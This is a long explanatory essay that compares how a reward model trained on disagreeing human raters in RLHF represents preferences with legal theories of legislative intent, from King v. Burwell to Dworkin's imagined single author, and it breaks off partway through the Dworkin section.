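# Reward models as readers of an imagined single author: what a reward fitted to disagreeing raters represents

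## Why ask whose intention a reward model carries?

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that from about 2022 turned raw language models into usable assistants. A human rater compares two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better; each such record is a label. The reward model learns from many thousands of labels to score responses that no rater has seen, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that score well.

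Raters often disagree, but a reward model fitted to their judgments gives each response a single score, as if one person with settled opinions had marked them all. It is not obvious whose opinions those would be, or whether the question makes sense. Courts face a much older version of this problem when they refer to the intention of a legislature whose members intended different things.

### From labels to a trained chatbot

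RLHF starts from a base model, a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing to continue text. A base model will continue harmful or useless text as readily as any other. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers correct this. Raters compare outputs, and developers combine their judgments where several raters looked at the same output. Developers then fit a reward model to these judgments and use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that score highly.

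*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a real case from MultiPref, a public collection of about 10,000 response pairs. The prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. The first response rejects physical discipline altogether, while the second lists some ways to do it. Four raters judge each pair in MultiPref, and each rater either calls a tie or marks one response as slightly or significantly better.

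Other developers collect labels differently. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they couldn't record a tie. Some products offer only a thumbs up or down. Developers also write pages of instructions for raters, which they normally don't publish. Before training, nearly everyone reduces the labels to a chosen response and a rejected one, which discards most of the detail.

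Suppose three raters choose the response that rejects physical discipline and one chooses the list. To get from such choices to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here y and y′ are two responses to the same prompt, and r is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities.

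Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and the sum runs over all the labels. A label that agrees with a wide gap in the scores adds almost nothing to the loss. A label that contradicts a gap of 5 adds about 5. Training shifts the scores until the total is as small as it will go.

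For the pet question taken alone, the arithmetic is short. With three labels one way and one the other, the loss is smallest when σ(gap) equals 3/4, which makes the gap ln 3, or about 1.10. (A real reward model has to fit thousands of other pairs with the same parameters, so it will not land exactly there.)

Researchers call the language model in training the policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the classical objective, which training tries to maximise:

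average r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy π moves away from its starting point π₀, typically a base model after some training on example answers. The number β sets how much weight the scores get relative to the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, each response would have a probability proportional to π₀(y given x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

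If the two responses start out equally likely, a gap of 1.10 means that training with β = 1 makes the first response three times as likely as the second. With β = 5, it becomes 243 times as likely, and the view of one rater in four almost disappears from what users read. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that flaws that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

### Reward models in 2026

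This recipe is less dominant than it was. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which had one pipeline with a reward model in the middle, to the systems of 2026, whose developers often train many specialist models and merge them. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer instead of a rater. Open-ended writing has no such check, and rubrics now compete with human preferences as the source of its reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of written criteria. A judge, often another language model, scores a response on each criterion, and a weighted sum of the scores can serve as the reward. AI feedback can also use a "constitution", a general list of principles that applies to every prompt.

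*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with the language model itself, which judges responses using rubrics and a small set of human annotations. Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon kept a Bradley–Terry reward model for the last of eight training stages in *Rufus-Air* (2026), using an existing open model instead of commissioning new labels. That stage raised their system's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, but they found the scores noisy, and useless for prompts with complicated constraints. Anthropic has moved towards written principles. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, the vast majority of its alignment training at the time of Claude 4 was chat-based RLHF data; it now also uses documents and conversations that follow Claude's constitution.

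So the reward model, once central to the recipe, is now one option among several. Written principles do not remove the disagreement. Somebody has to choose them, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views, and that somebody must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

### Why raters disagree

Raters often disagree. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual labels in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a collection of 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging when raters favoured opposite responses, but left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. By this count, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per pair.

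Some of the disagreement is error. Raters miss a false statement, or notice it but differ on how much it matters. Faulty responses contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguity. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response was a first-person speech about being robust and scalable, and the other was a database prompt ready for a command. Both are fair readings of the request, and similar ambiguity appeared in about a fifth of the diverging pairs. The instructions to raters can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. These raters are answering different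 questions, and better instructions would remove part of the conflict.

Raters also disagree because they want different things. Length was the most frequent cause in both collections. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response used 356 words and the other 53. The pet question belongs here too, with rather more at stake. Zhang and colleagues report that such individual leanings influence over 75% of disagreements, but that figure also includes different readings of unclear prompts, so it overstates the effect of values and tastes alone.

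Averaging reduces error because raters' mistakes scatter around a right answer and tend to cancel as more raters are added. But if 60% of people think nobody should ever hit a pet and 40% think a light smack is fine, adding raters only makes the estimate settle at 60–40. That split describes the people in the pool, and it may well change if raters are recruited in another country, even though the two responses they compare are the same.

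The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in one rater. Four people produce a score gap of 1.10 when one of them firmly dissents, and so does a single rater who judges the same pair four times and wavers once. Under the usual reading, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, raters are interchangeable and their conflicts are noise around a shared truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting one score amounts to combining their votes under a rule that most developers never consciously chose.

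Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difference shows up in practice by training Bradley–Terry reward models on majority labels and measuring how strongly each one favoured its preferred response. On MultiPref, the average probability was 0.786 where the raters agreed and 0.798 where they diverged. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 0.669 and 0.663, still close together. HelpSteer2 showed a small difference in the expected direction (0.751 against 0.722). The models were small by current standards and the test sets had a few hundred pairs, so the near-absence of a gap matters more than the exact numbers.

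In *Hidden Consensus*, a study from Malaysia, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to show that several answers can be acceptable at once. For example, the country's independence dates from 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya, but from 1963 if one means Malaysia with Sabah and Sarawak. They had 20 participants mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three responses won a majority.

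That headline result is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if each of them had tossed a coin weighted to 65%, about 80% of prompts would have come out the same way. The written reasons that participants gave are better evidence, because they often reflect coherent local or cultural points of view. The independence example doesn't depend on statistics, since adding more raters would not make 1957 a wrong answer.

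### One score, many people

A reward model ranks responses as a single consistent person would, whatever data it is trained on. If it scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. A group's majority preferences can lack this consistency. Even if each of three raters ranks the responses consistently, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to Lambert, the justification for using a single score in RLHF is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, though the idea of scoring choices on one scale is centuries old. The theorem, which applies to one person at a time, shows that someone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising one numerical quantity. Lambert adds that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, since the preferences shift over time and with the framing of the question.

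The same mismatch has long existed in law. Hundreds of legislators vote for a statute, some for opposite reasons, and judges then ask what the legislature meant. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, holds that such talk is unavoidable but that legislative intent is a fiction, so Congress has no hidden intentions to find. Others have compared RLHF with law. Coyne describes raters, in one of the roles they can play, as a "mini-legislature", and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares RLHF with Ronald Dworkin's and Cass Sunstein's theories of legal reasoning, mainly to find better training methods. One large difference is that legislators vote on a text they can read, while raters judge a few pairs each and never vote on the resulting scores.

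Someone who says that a reward model carries an intention could mean that it records a real one: the raters share an aim, their labels are imperfect evidence of it, and training recovers it. This is probably right for many prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it holds well enough when raters understand the criterion the same way, have stable views, and face a rating task that does not distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad response meet these conditions. The claim is hard to defend on the pet question, because the raters want opposite things. The best defense there is that the shared intention lies somewhere else, for instance in the developer's instructions.

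A different claim is that training constructs a fictional intention. Nobody holds the exact ranking in the scores, yet people can usefully read it as the ranking of one imagined person, and can do so well or badly. No published work seems to argue this outright for reward models. The argument has to combine legal theory, the mathematics of voting and experiments on reward models, and it may not hold up.

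On the deflationary view, talk of intention adds nothing. A score summarizes data, and it need not represent anyone's intention, just as an average household size of 2.5 need not describe any actual household. Ghafouri and colleagues lend this view some support by arguing that many labels reflect no preference. Raters must give an answer even about a routine greeting, and some give very different answers to similar items. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If some labels reflect no one's view, it is hard to treat a score fitted to them as someone's view.

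The claims differ on what would make the gap of 1.10 on the pet question a mistake. If the score records an intention, the gap is wrong when the raters' common aim favoured the list. If the intention is a fiction, the gap is wrong when no sensible person could hold that opinion together with the rest of the scores, for example by ruling out a tap on a dog's nose while recommending a shock collar. If the score is only a statistic, the gap is wrong only if new raters do not split about three to one.

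## How do courts find an intention in a law whose makers disagreed?

In 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law. It let each state run an "Exchange", a marketplace where people compare and buy insurance, and required the federal government to run one in any state that declined. People with modest incomes could get tax credits towards the cost, but the tax code tied the credits to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015, according to Justia's summary of *King v. Burwell* (2015), only 16 states and the District of Columbia had set up their own exchanges. If the phrase excluded federal exchanges, as it seemed to, five or six million people in the other 34 states stood to lose their credits.

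Four Virginians who didn't want insurance took the question to the Supreme Court. The Act required most people to buy insurance or make a payment, but it exempted anyone for whom insurance would cost more than 8% of income, and without the credits the four would have been exempt. The government argued that Congress had intended the credits to be available on every exchange, and in June 2015 the Court agreed, six to three.

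The government's claim is phrased as a claim about what somebody had in mind. Hundreds of people voted on the Act, many probably without thinking about that phrase, so it is not clear what would make the claim true.

### Why sceptics say there is nothing to find

Intent scepticism is the view that a legislature has no shared intention on the questions courts must decide. Its slogan comes from the title of a 1992 article by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. As Doerfler reconstructs it, Shepsle's argument rests on the difficulty of combining what individual legislators want.

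Part of the difficulty is that majorities of legislators, like majorities of raters, can have circular preferences. Suppose most members prefer bill X to bill Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If the chamber first votes on X against Y and then on the winner against Z, Z becomes law. If it starts with Y against Z, X becomes law. The members and their preferences are the same in both cases, so the result partly reflects the wishes of whoever set the order of votes.

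Members can also back the same bill for opposite reasons. One votes for a healthcare scheme because she expects it to work. Another expects it to fail, but votes for it because it will look like action. Both votes count in favour, but the two members share no aim that a judge could carry out.

This scepticism is widespread. In *Inside Congress's Mind*, the legal scholar John Manning finds it in schools of legal thought that agree on little else. Max Radin, a legal realist, wrote in 1930 that the chance of several hundred legislators having the same specific situations in mind was "infinitesimally small". Justice Antonin Scalia, the best-known advocate of holding judges to the enacted words (textualism), thought legislatures had no intent on 99.99% of the questions of interpretation that reach the courts. Ronald Dworkin added that even a judge with a full list of every member's intentions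 would still have to decide how to combine them.

The argument from circular preferences has decent replies. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey pointed out that real legislatures are much more stable than the theory predicts. The linguist Timothy Grinsell noticed that one person can also make circular judgments when applying a word such as "healthy" that combines several criteria, yet nobody infers from this that individuals have no intentions. Neither reply does much to resolve cases where members vote the same way for opposite reasons.

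### The missing delegation

Doerfler agrees with Shepsle's conclusion but thinks that both Shepsle and the critics have misidentified the problem. People can have matching intentions without having a shared intention. Two strangers walking side by side through a park each intend to walk through it, but they are not taking a walk together. Walking together requires each to intend that *we* walk, to know that the other intends this too, and to try to coordinate with the other, for instance by keeping the same pace.

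People can also share an intention that most of them have never considered. If two friends plan a trip and one leaves the destination to the other, both are committed to going wherever the second friend picks. A corporation can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they accept that the general counsel decides legal strategy. A group can therefore have an intention even if its members disagree or don't know about it, provided that they have handed the decision to someone.

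On this account, the government's claim in *King* could be literally true in two ways. Members might have shared an intention about the phrase itself, but that is hopeless as a factual claim, since congressional staff say most members don't read the text of bills. Or members might have shared some other commitment that settled the phrase's meaning indirectly, such as treating the views of the bill's drafters or sponsors as their own. Several scholars and judges believe Congress works roughly this way.

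Doerfler's evidence against them is fairly strong. Members often make speeches that disavow a committee's or sponsor's interpretation, which would be odd if they had agreed to be bound by it. In 2013 Senator Mike Lee complained that the Senate was debating a gun bill before any senator had seen its language. The complaint makes sense only if senators vote on language they may interpret for themselves, not on a deal the sponsors have struck. Staff have also told researchers that they sometimes put things in a committee's report that they could not get into the statute.

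Amendments make things worse. A new ending changes how an audience understands the early scenes of a film, even if the second screenwriter leaves those scenes alone. In the same way, an amendment from the floor can change the sense of sections that a committee wrote, and nobody has the job of reconciling the committee's intentions with those of the amenders. Members do delegate the drafting of a bill. Doerfler's point is that they don't delegate authority over what it means. (Raters may or may not have delegated more than this to the developer who instructs them.)

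A few real shared intentions survive this argument. When Congress votes, it intends to enact the text. It has also adopted general definitions, such as one under which "person" includes corporations, so a judge can fairly say that Congress intends the word that way. This kind of literal intention was awkward for the government in *King*, because the Affordable Care Act defines "State" as the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which leaves out the federal government.

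### A generic author

Courts cannot stop talking about intention, because even easy readings of a law depend on an author who is trying to do something. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities within 60 days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, so read literally, the condition was met long ago. Everyone understands the law to mean a declaration made for the present conflict, because its point was clearly to stop presidents from fighting without approval. Similarly, "discharge" can mean firing a gun, but no court has read it that way in a law against the "discharge" of employees because of their race.

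Statements about what Congress intended are thus indispensable but, taken literally, nearly always false. Doerfler's solution is fictionalism, the view that such statements belong to a useful pretence. When children play cops and robbers, "Mary has a gun" is literally false. But within the game twigs count as guns, so the statement is right or wrong depending on whether Mary is holding a twig.

Readers of a statute pretend that a single author wrote the whole text. They know only what the text and its context reveal about her. A claim about legislative intent is apt if and only if readers would attribute the same intention to her just because she wrote that text in that context.

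For this test, Doerfler limits the context to information that the author could expect her readers to have in mind as well. A law professor who sets an exam deadline of 5 pm on "the special day", meaning her wedding anniversary, has not told her students when the exam is due. Citizens are among the readers of a statute, so a judge who looks beyond the enacted text should not favour a committee report that hardly anyone outside Congress has seen over newspaper coverage that millions have read. Doerfler thinks most judges and scholars get this wrong, because they read statutes as if eavesdropping on legislators who are talking only to each other.

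Once the context is fixed, the interpreter asks what the author most plausibly meant. Doerfler applies this question to *King* three times. If the context is only the neighbouring sections, the challengers look right. One section invites states to establish exchanges, and another requires the federal government to establish them where states don't. An author who draws that contrast and then writes "State" probably means a state rather than the federal government.

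But the Act as a whole supports the government's reading. On the narrow reading, Congress created federal exchanges at which no "qualified individual" could shop, and required them to report information about tax credits that none of their customers could receive. The government's position is stronger still if the context also includes public debate. Supporters had repeatedly described the reform as a three-legged stool: insurers must accept sick customers, everyone must buy insurance, and the government helps those who cannot afford it. A reader who knew this would conclude that the author of the phrase had made a mistake. Doerfler thinks this wide context was probably the right one.

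So the same imagined author means one thing in the first context and the opposite in the third. Imagining her doesn't determine which context applies, so Doerfler chooses one using a theory of communication and a view about who laws are addressed to. Both seem reasonable, but a judge who thinks that statutes are addressed mainly to officials would accept the same imagined author and give her different intentions.

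The generic author closely resembles what Scalia called "objectified" intent, the intent that a reasonable person would gather from a law's text, read alongside the rest of the law. Manning describes it as the meaning that a reasonable person who knows the relevant social and linguistic conventions would attach to the enacted words. Doerfler presents the generic author as a more precise version of the same idea. The main difference is that Manning gives clear evidence of how people use words priority over evidence of what policy they were pursuing. Doerfler doubts that an interpreter can usually separate the two kinds of evidence, because it is hard to know how someone is using a word without knowing what she is trying to do.

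Dissenting in *King v. Burwell*, Scalia wrote that "Words no longer have meaning" if an exchange that no state established counts as "established by the State". A stricter view of drafting errors may explain this better than a narrow view of context, since Scalia's own formula takes in the rest of the law. In a 1994 dissent, he insisted that a court should correct a drafting error only when the meaning that the legislature failed to express is "absolutely clear". People are much more forgiving in conversation, where a guest who asks for the salt while pointing at the pepper will usually get the pepper. The drafting of the Affordable Care Act gives some support to the forgiving approach, since the law contains three different sections numbered 1563, as Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out in *King*.

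### A reasonable legislator

A generic author can have foolish aims. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, two Harvard professors, argued in their influential 1958 teaching materials that judges should instead presume the legislature consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". They did not offer this presumption as a way to discover what legislators had in mind, since they thought the legislature had most likely not considered the matter in a hard case.

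In their method, a judge first decides what purpose to attribute to the statute, then chooses the reading that best serves that purpose, as long as the wording allows it. The presumption lets the judge treat the law as a workable means to a sensible end, which the text alone may not establish.

Most of Roberts's opinion follows this pattern. He draws the law's purpose from recent history. In the 1990s several states made insurers accept sick customers at ordinary prices, and healthy people responded by waiting until they fell ill to buy insurance. In Washington State, premiums rose by 78% in three years. By 1999, 17 of the state's 19 private insurers had left the market and the other two had announced that they would. Massachusetts avoided this in 2006 by also requiring people to buy insurance and giving them tax credits to help pay for it, and its uninsured rate fell to 2.6%. Congress adopted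 a version of the Massachusetts package.

Roberts then compared the readings. In 2014 about 87% of people who bought insurance on a federal exchange used the credits. Without the credits, nearly all of them would fall under the 8% exemption, so the duty to buy would largely disappear too. One study predicted that premiums would rise by 47% and enrolment would fall by 70%; another predicted 35% and 69%. Roberts concluded that it was "implausible that Congress meant the Act to operate in this manner", though the Court conceded that the challengers had strong arguments from plain meaning.

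The challengers argued that Congress wanted states to run the exchanges and used the credits as an incentive, believing that no state would refuse. A reasonable legislator could want that, and it would explain the wording better than a drafting error does. The best answer, which a SCOTUSblog commentary credits to Roberts, is that the Act expressly provides for states that decline to run an exchange, so it would be strange to wreck their insurance markets for declining. This answer relies on the rest of the statute, and presuming that legislators are reasonable would not have been enough to decide between the two purposes.

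In *King*, the generic author and the reasonable legislator lead to the same result because the evidence of purpose was public and plentiful. They are more likely to lead to different results in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), an example used in *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (Poslajko, 2025). The Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination "against any individual because of his race", but the Supreme Court allowed private companies to run voluntary affirmative action programmes, on the ground that Congress had intended the Act to help non-white Americans. A reader who knew only that someone had written "any individual" could easily miss that exception. A judge who starts from the law's social aim and asks what a sensible person with that aim would want can find it more easily.

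Doerfler prefers the generic author partly for this reason. Listeners presume that any speaker is being cooperative and making sense, so if "reasonable" means only that, the generic author and the reasonable one are the same. A judge who takes "reasonable" to mean more needs a theory of what good legislators do, and people disagree about that for political reasons.

Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, openly accepts the richer understanding. He distinguishes a law's subjective purpose, which is what its makers actually wanted, from its objective purpose, which is what a reasonable author would want a law of that kind to achieve. At its most abstract, the objective purpose includes the legal system's basic values, such as equality and fair procedure, so a judge can find in a statute a protection that no legislator thought of. The makers' actual aims still count, though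 how much depends on the type of text, and the judge must choose a meaning that the language allows.

Labels can be read in the same range of ways. Suppose that on the pet question, three raters chose the refusal and one chose the list. An onlooker who imagines that a single generic person gave all four labels would say that she opposes hitting pets but wavered once. An onlooker who also assumes she is reasonable can credit her with a sensible aim, such as protecting animals, and discard the label for the list because it doesn't serve that aim. An onlooker who follows Barak might favour the refusal even if three of the four raters had chosen the list. Crediting the imagined author with more virtues makes the account of what she wants depend less on the actual labels.

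### Could a legislature have intentions of its own?

Some theorists think no pretence is necessary. In *Legislative Intent and Agency*, Collins and Tan define realists as people who think legislative intention depends entirely on facts about the legislators or the legislature. Realists think the intention is settled by the time the law passes, so judges can discover it but cannot contribute to it.

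Richard Ekins, an Oxford legal theorist, has given the best-known recent defence of this view. He agrees that adding up individual intentions is a mistake, a point that *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, a review in The New Rambler, finds persuasive. He argues that legislators act jointly, through procedures that put the same proposal before all of them, and that they intend the text to mean what a reasonable sole legislator would probably have intended by it. His account keeps the imagined author, but as part of what real legislators have in mind.

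This solution depends on legislators thinking that way, and Doerfler objects that many members of Congress publicly say they don't when they urge courts to give special weight to committee reports and the statements of key legislators. Ekins is describing a well-functioning legislature and, as Manning notes, accepts that Congress struggles to legislate coherently because so many people in it can block a bill. His account probably fits the British Parliament better.

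Collins and Tan want a realism about legislative intention that holds for ordinary legislatures, where members don't agree on what a text means. Many haven't read it or thought about it, and some conceal their real views when they bargain and vote. Even if all the members agreed, that would not be enough to make their view the legislature's. Every member of a university might hold the same political opinion, but it would not be the university's opinion if the university had never adopted it through its own procedures.

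Collins and Tan attribute the intention to the legislature itself. They rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role among other states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. Someone who intends to eat cake, for example, believes she can eat it, prefers eating it to leaving it, and is disposed to put it in her mouth. Collins and Tan argue that a legislature can also have states related in this way. Its procedures and structures shape commitments that outlast its current members. The intention behind a new statute depends on how the statute relates to all these other commitments, and it can differ from anything individual legislators think or know.

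This theory easily accommodates members who never read the bill. But in practice, a judge who adopted it would read the statute beside the rest of the law and look for coherence, much as a judge who imagined a single author would. In *King*, the legislature's commitments would include the definition of "State" and the provisions that require every exchange, including federal ones, to publicise the tax credits. These support opposite readings. Collins and Tan would have to say that the legislature nevertheless had a definite intention, while a fictionalist need only say that one reading is better. Collins and Tan also leave open whether judges should follow legislative intention once they have found it.

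In *Congress Is an It* (Emory Law Journal, 2024), Brian Feinstein makes a different case for realism, based on how Congress now works. He uses nine decades of congressional data and case studies of bills to argue that Shepsle's slogan is out of date. The majority party now gives the jobs that produce committee reports and similar documents to members who are loyal to its positions, and it sidelines those members on bills where it prefers other drafters. Feinstein concludes that for laws of recent decades, these documents are good evidence of what the winning coalition wanted.

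If this is right, it partly restores the case for using legislative history, which Doerfler had weakened. An agent whom the majority picked for orthodoxy is more likely to share its aims. But being able to predict what members would say does not give the agent authority to say it for them, and members who vote with their party can still reject a report's reading of the text. A disciplined coalition may also have a clear plan to subsidise insurance but no view about one phrase in the tax code.

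Poslajko attacks realism's strongest claim, that a parliament is an agent with intentions over and above those of its members, and that these intentions fix what statutes mean. This claim is in some respects bolder than what Collins and Tan assert, though their theory is the most recent example of the approach. Poslajko argues that legislatures are not complex enough to have such intentions. Collins and Tan accept that an intention has a definite content only within a large web of other states, so the dispute is about whether a parliament's web is large enough.

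There is some reason to doubt that a legislature is an agent with beliefs and intentions of its own. When people say they intend to eat cake, observers can check by seeing whether they eat it. A legislature mostly acts by enacting more text, so a judge who wants to know what it believes must consult other statutes, which also need interpreting. Poslajko adds that weaker forms of realism don't deliver what realists wanted, and favours a constructivist or fictionalist view. These doubts don't count much against Feinstein, whose account requires only a coalition with a plan.

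### When an invented intention passes for a fact

Roberts's sentence about what it is "implausible that Congress meant" reads like a finding of fact, such as a finding that a witness was unlikely to have been in Chicago. If the fictionalists are right, there was no such fact. The Court chose between two readings, preferring the one that fitted the structure of the Act and avoided a collapse of insurance markets. The objection is that talk of intention presents this choice as a discovery about what some words meant. Collins and Tan report a related complaint by Paul Craig about the constitutional theorist T.R.S. Allan, who holds that judges partly construct legislative intent. Craig complains that Allan keeps calling intent a metaphor without making clear what it is a metaphor for.

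Manning accepts that legislative intent is a metaphor and tries to explain what it stands for. An interpreter cannot identify the intention of Congress as a plain fact without first deciding what counts as a decision by Congress. Textualists want legislators to be able to strike bargains that hold, and bargains often depend on exact wording. The followers of Hart and Sacks think that Congress passes laws to make policy, so courts respect Congress best by carrying out that policy. These are views about how government should work, and knowing English well cannot settle which is right.

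The objection is weaker in easy cases. Readers don't need a constitutional theory to see that "discharge" has nothing to do with cannons, and they would agree whatever their politics. In such cases the generic author works as Doerfler intends, and inferring what she meant from her words is about as factual as inferring what a stranger meant by a note.

The result in *King* depended on how much context to consider and how readily to assume a drafting mistake, and imagining a single author could not settle either question. Talk of intent may also shield judges from blame for such choices, but that is a separate charge. Manning's remedy is for judges to argue for these choices openly. Roberts could have written that the Act works only if the credits are available everywhere, and that courts should prefer a reading that makes a statute work over the most natural reading of its words. Scalia's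 real disagreement was with the second claim.

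## What does Dworkin's imagined single author add?

Manning wanted judges to defend openly the choices that talk of legislative intent can hide. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, made those choices part of his method. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he asks judges to read the law as if one author had made all of it. He accepts that a judge's own view of justice will partly determine what this author stands for.

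Dworkin's author has also written far more than the generic author or the reasonable legislator, whom judges imagine behind a single statute. Her work includes statutes and court decisions that many people made over a long period, often while disagreeing.

### Reading a practice for its point

Dworkin calls his method constructive interpretation. The interpreter gives a practice a purpose that makes it "the best possible example of the form or genre" it belongs to (quoted in Christie's review, *Dworkin's "Empire"*). The purposes come mainly from the interpreter, whereas a listener in a conversation tries to learn what the speaker had in mind. The interpreter still treats the practice as if someone had decided to pursue one set of aims, even if no such person ever existed.

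Dworkin's example is courtesy. Suppose polite people take off their hats to nobles. In time they start to think the custom has a point, such as showing respect, and then argue about who deserves respect and whether hats are a good way to show it. The rules change as a result. But someone who strongly favors equality can't claim that courtesy has required people to share their wealth all along, because that has too little to do with what polite people do.

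The best-known illustration is a parlour game in which several novelists draw lots and one writes an opening chapter. Each of the others then reads everything so far and adds a chapter, trying to make the whole as good a novel as possible. The novel has to read as "the work of a single author", so they can't write separate stories whose characters merely share names.

In *Natural Law Revisited* (1982), Dworkin imagines that a novelist late in the chain receives the early sections of *A Christmas Carol* as the story so far. She could read Scrooge as born wicked or as a good man corrupted by a greedy society. If the chapters about his youth show that he was kind, the born-wicked reading fails the test of fit. If both readings fit, she applies the test of justification and chooses the one that makes the better book, which will probably depend on how she thinks real people become like Scrooge.

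A reading need not fit the text perfectly. She may think that the born-wicked reading gives a truer picture of people, although a few incidents contradict it. She must then decide whether a more revealing book with some errors in its plot is better than a tidier and shallower one. But nobody can read an Agatha Christie mystery as a philosophical novel about death, however good that novel would be, because too much of the book would have nothing to do with its supposed subject.

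Judges continue a chain too, Dworkin argues, but for them "better" means closer to what a just legal system would do.

### Four accidents and a telephone call

Dworkin applies the method to the case of a mother who sues a careless driver for emotional injury after learning by telephone that the driver has run over her son. Courts have already compensated relatives who saw such accidents, and two principles might explain why. Under the first, the driver must compensate people who were in physical danger themselves, and under the second, anyone whose distress the driver could reasonably have foreseen.

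Four invented decisions show how the tests would work. The last column adds the principle, which some judges might prefer, that nobody should recover money for emotional injury.

| Relative who sued | Result | Physical danger | Foreseeable distress | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother holding the victim's hand | Won | Explains | Explains | Mistake |
| Brother cycling beside the victim | Won | Explains | Explains | Mistake |
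| Father watching from an upstairs window | Won | Mistake | Explains | Mistake |
| Aunt who heard by letter a month later | Lost | Explains | Mistake | Explains |

(The aunt's defeat counts against foreseeability because any driver can foresee that a victim's relatives will be upset, however they get the news.)

Suppose the judge requires a principle to explain at least three of the four results. The no-recovery principle explains only one, so it fails, even if the judge thinks it would be the best rule for society. The other two pass, but they give different results for the mother on the telephone, because she was never in danger but her distress was easy to foresee.

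The judge must now ask which principle is more just. In Dworkin's example, the judge prefers foreseeability because it better respects the rights that accident victims ought to have. Dworkin sees no difference of principle between seeing an accident and hearing about it. Another judge, worried about fraudulent claims and expensive insurance, might choose the danger principle based on the same four decisions. Both would have read the record competently, and they would disagree about justice.

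Dworkin treats the threshold of fit as a rule of thumb. It saves a judge from working out which of two acceptable principles fits slightly better, but a far more just principle may pass with a weaker fit. The underlying question is always which account makes the past look better overall.

Judges also need a view about what a principle has to fit. One judge may require it to fit the reasons that earlier judges gave, while another requires it to fit only who won. The second judge could accept that negligence law exists to reduce the total cost of accidents, even if no earlier court said so.

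### When is a past decision a mistake?

A judge who adopts the foreseeability principle has to treat the decision against the aunt as a mistake. It is easy to set aside one odd result in four, but sometimes a judge must consider discarding a whole line of cases.

Dworkin supposes that courts have always refused to let clients sue lawyers for negligence, although patients can sue doctors. The judge thinks this is unjust. Others defend it by arguing that lawyers owe duties to the courts and to justice, which would make it unfair to hold them liable to clients too. If the judge accepts this principle as part of the law, the record is coherent but contains something he believes is wrong. If he rejects it, he can ignore or overrule the whole line of cases, but he then has to say that earlier judges acted without principle, and he treats the lawyer in front of him worse than they treated other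 lawyers.

Dworkin tells the judge to decide which flaw is worse, and offers no formula for doing so. In this example, the case for calling the rule a mistake is stronger because courts treat other professions differently. A judge who believes in consumers' rights has a much weaker case if manufacturers of defective products have won every lawsuit for decades. To find a strong principle of consumer protection in that record, he would have to treat every one of those decisions as a mistake.

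According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning*, Dworkin also gives priority to a principle's fit with the area of law to which a case belongs. If a principle fits accident law badly, a good fit with contract law does not usually make up for that in an accident case. But judges can sometimes redraw the boundaries between areas of law, especially when the public no longer sees a reason for them.

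### Why the state should be consistent

Suppose the judge in the telephone case believes nobody should recover for emotional injury. A higher court made the earlier decisions, so he can't overrule them, but he could limit their effect by compensating only relatives who saw the accident. Dworkin calls a judge who reasons this way an instrumentalist, meaning someone who uses the law only to make the future better. At first, it is hard to see why this judge should extend what he regards as an error.

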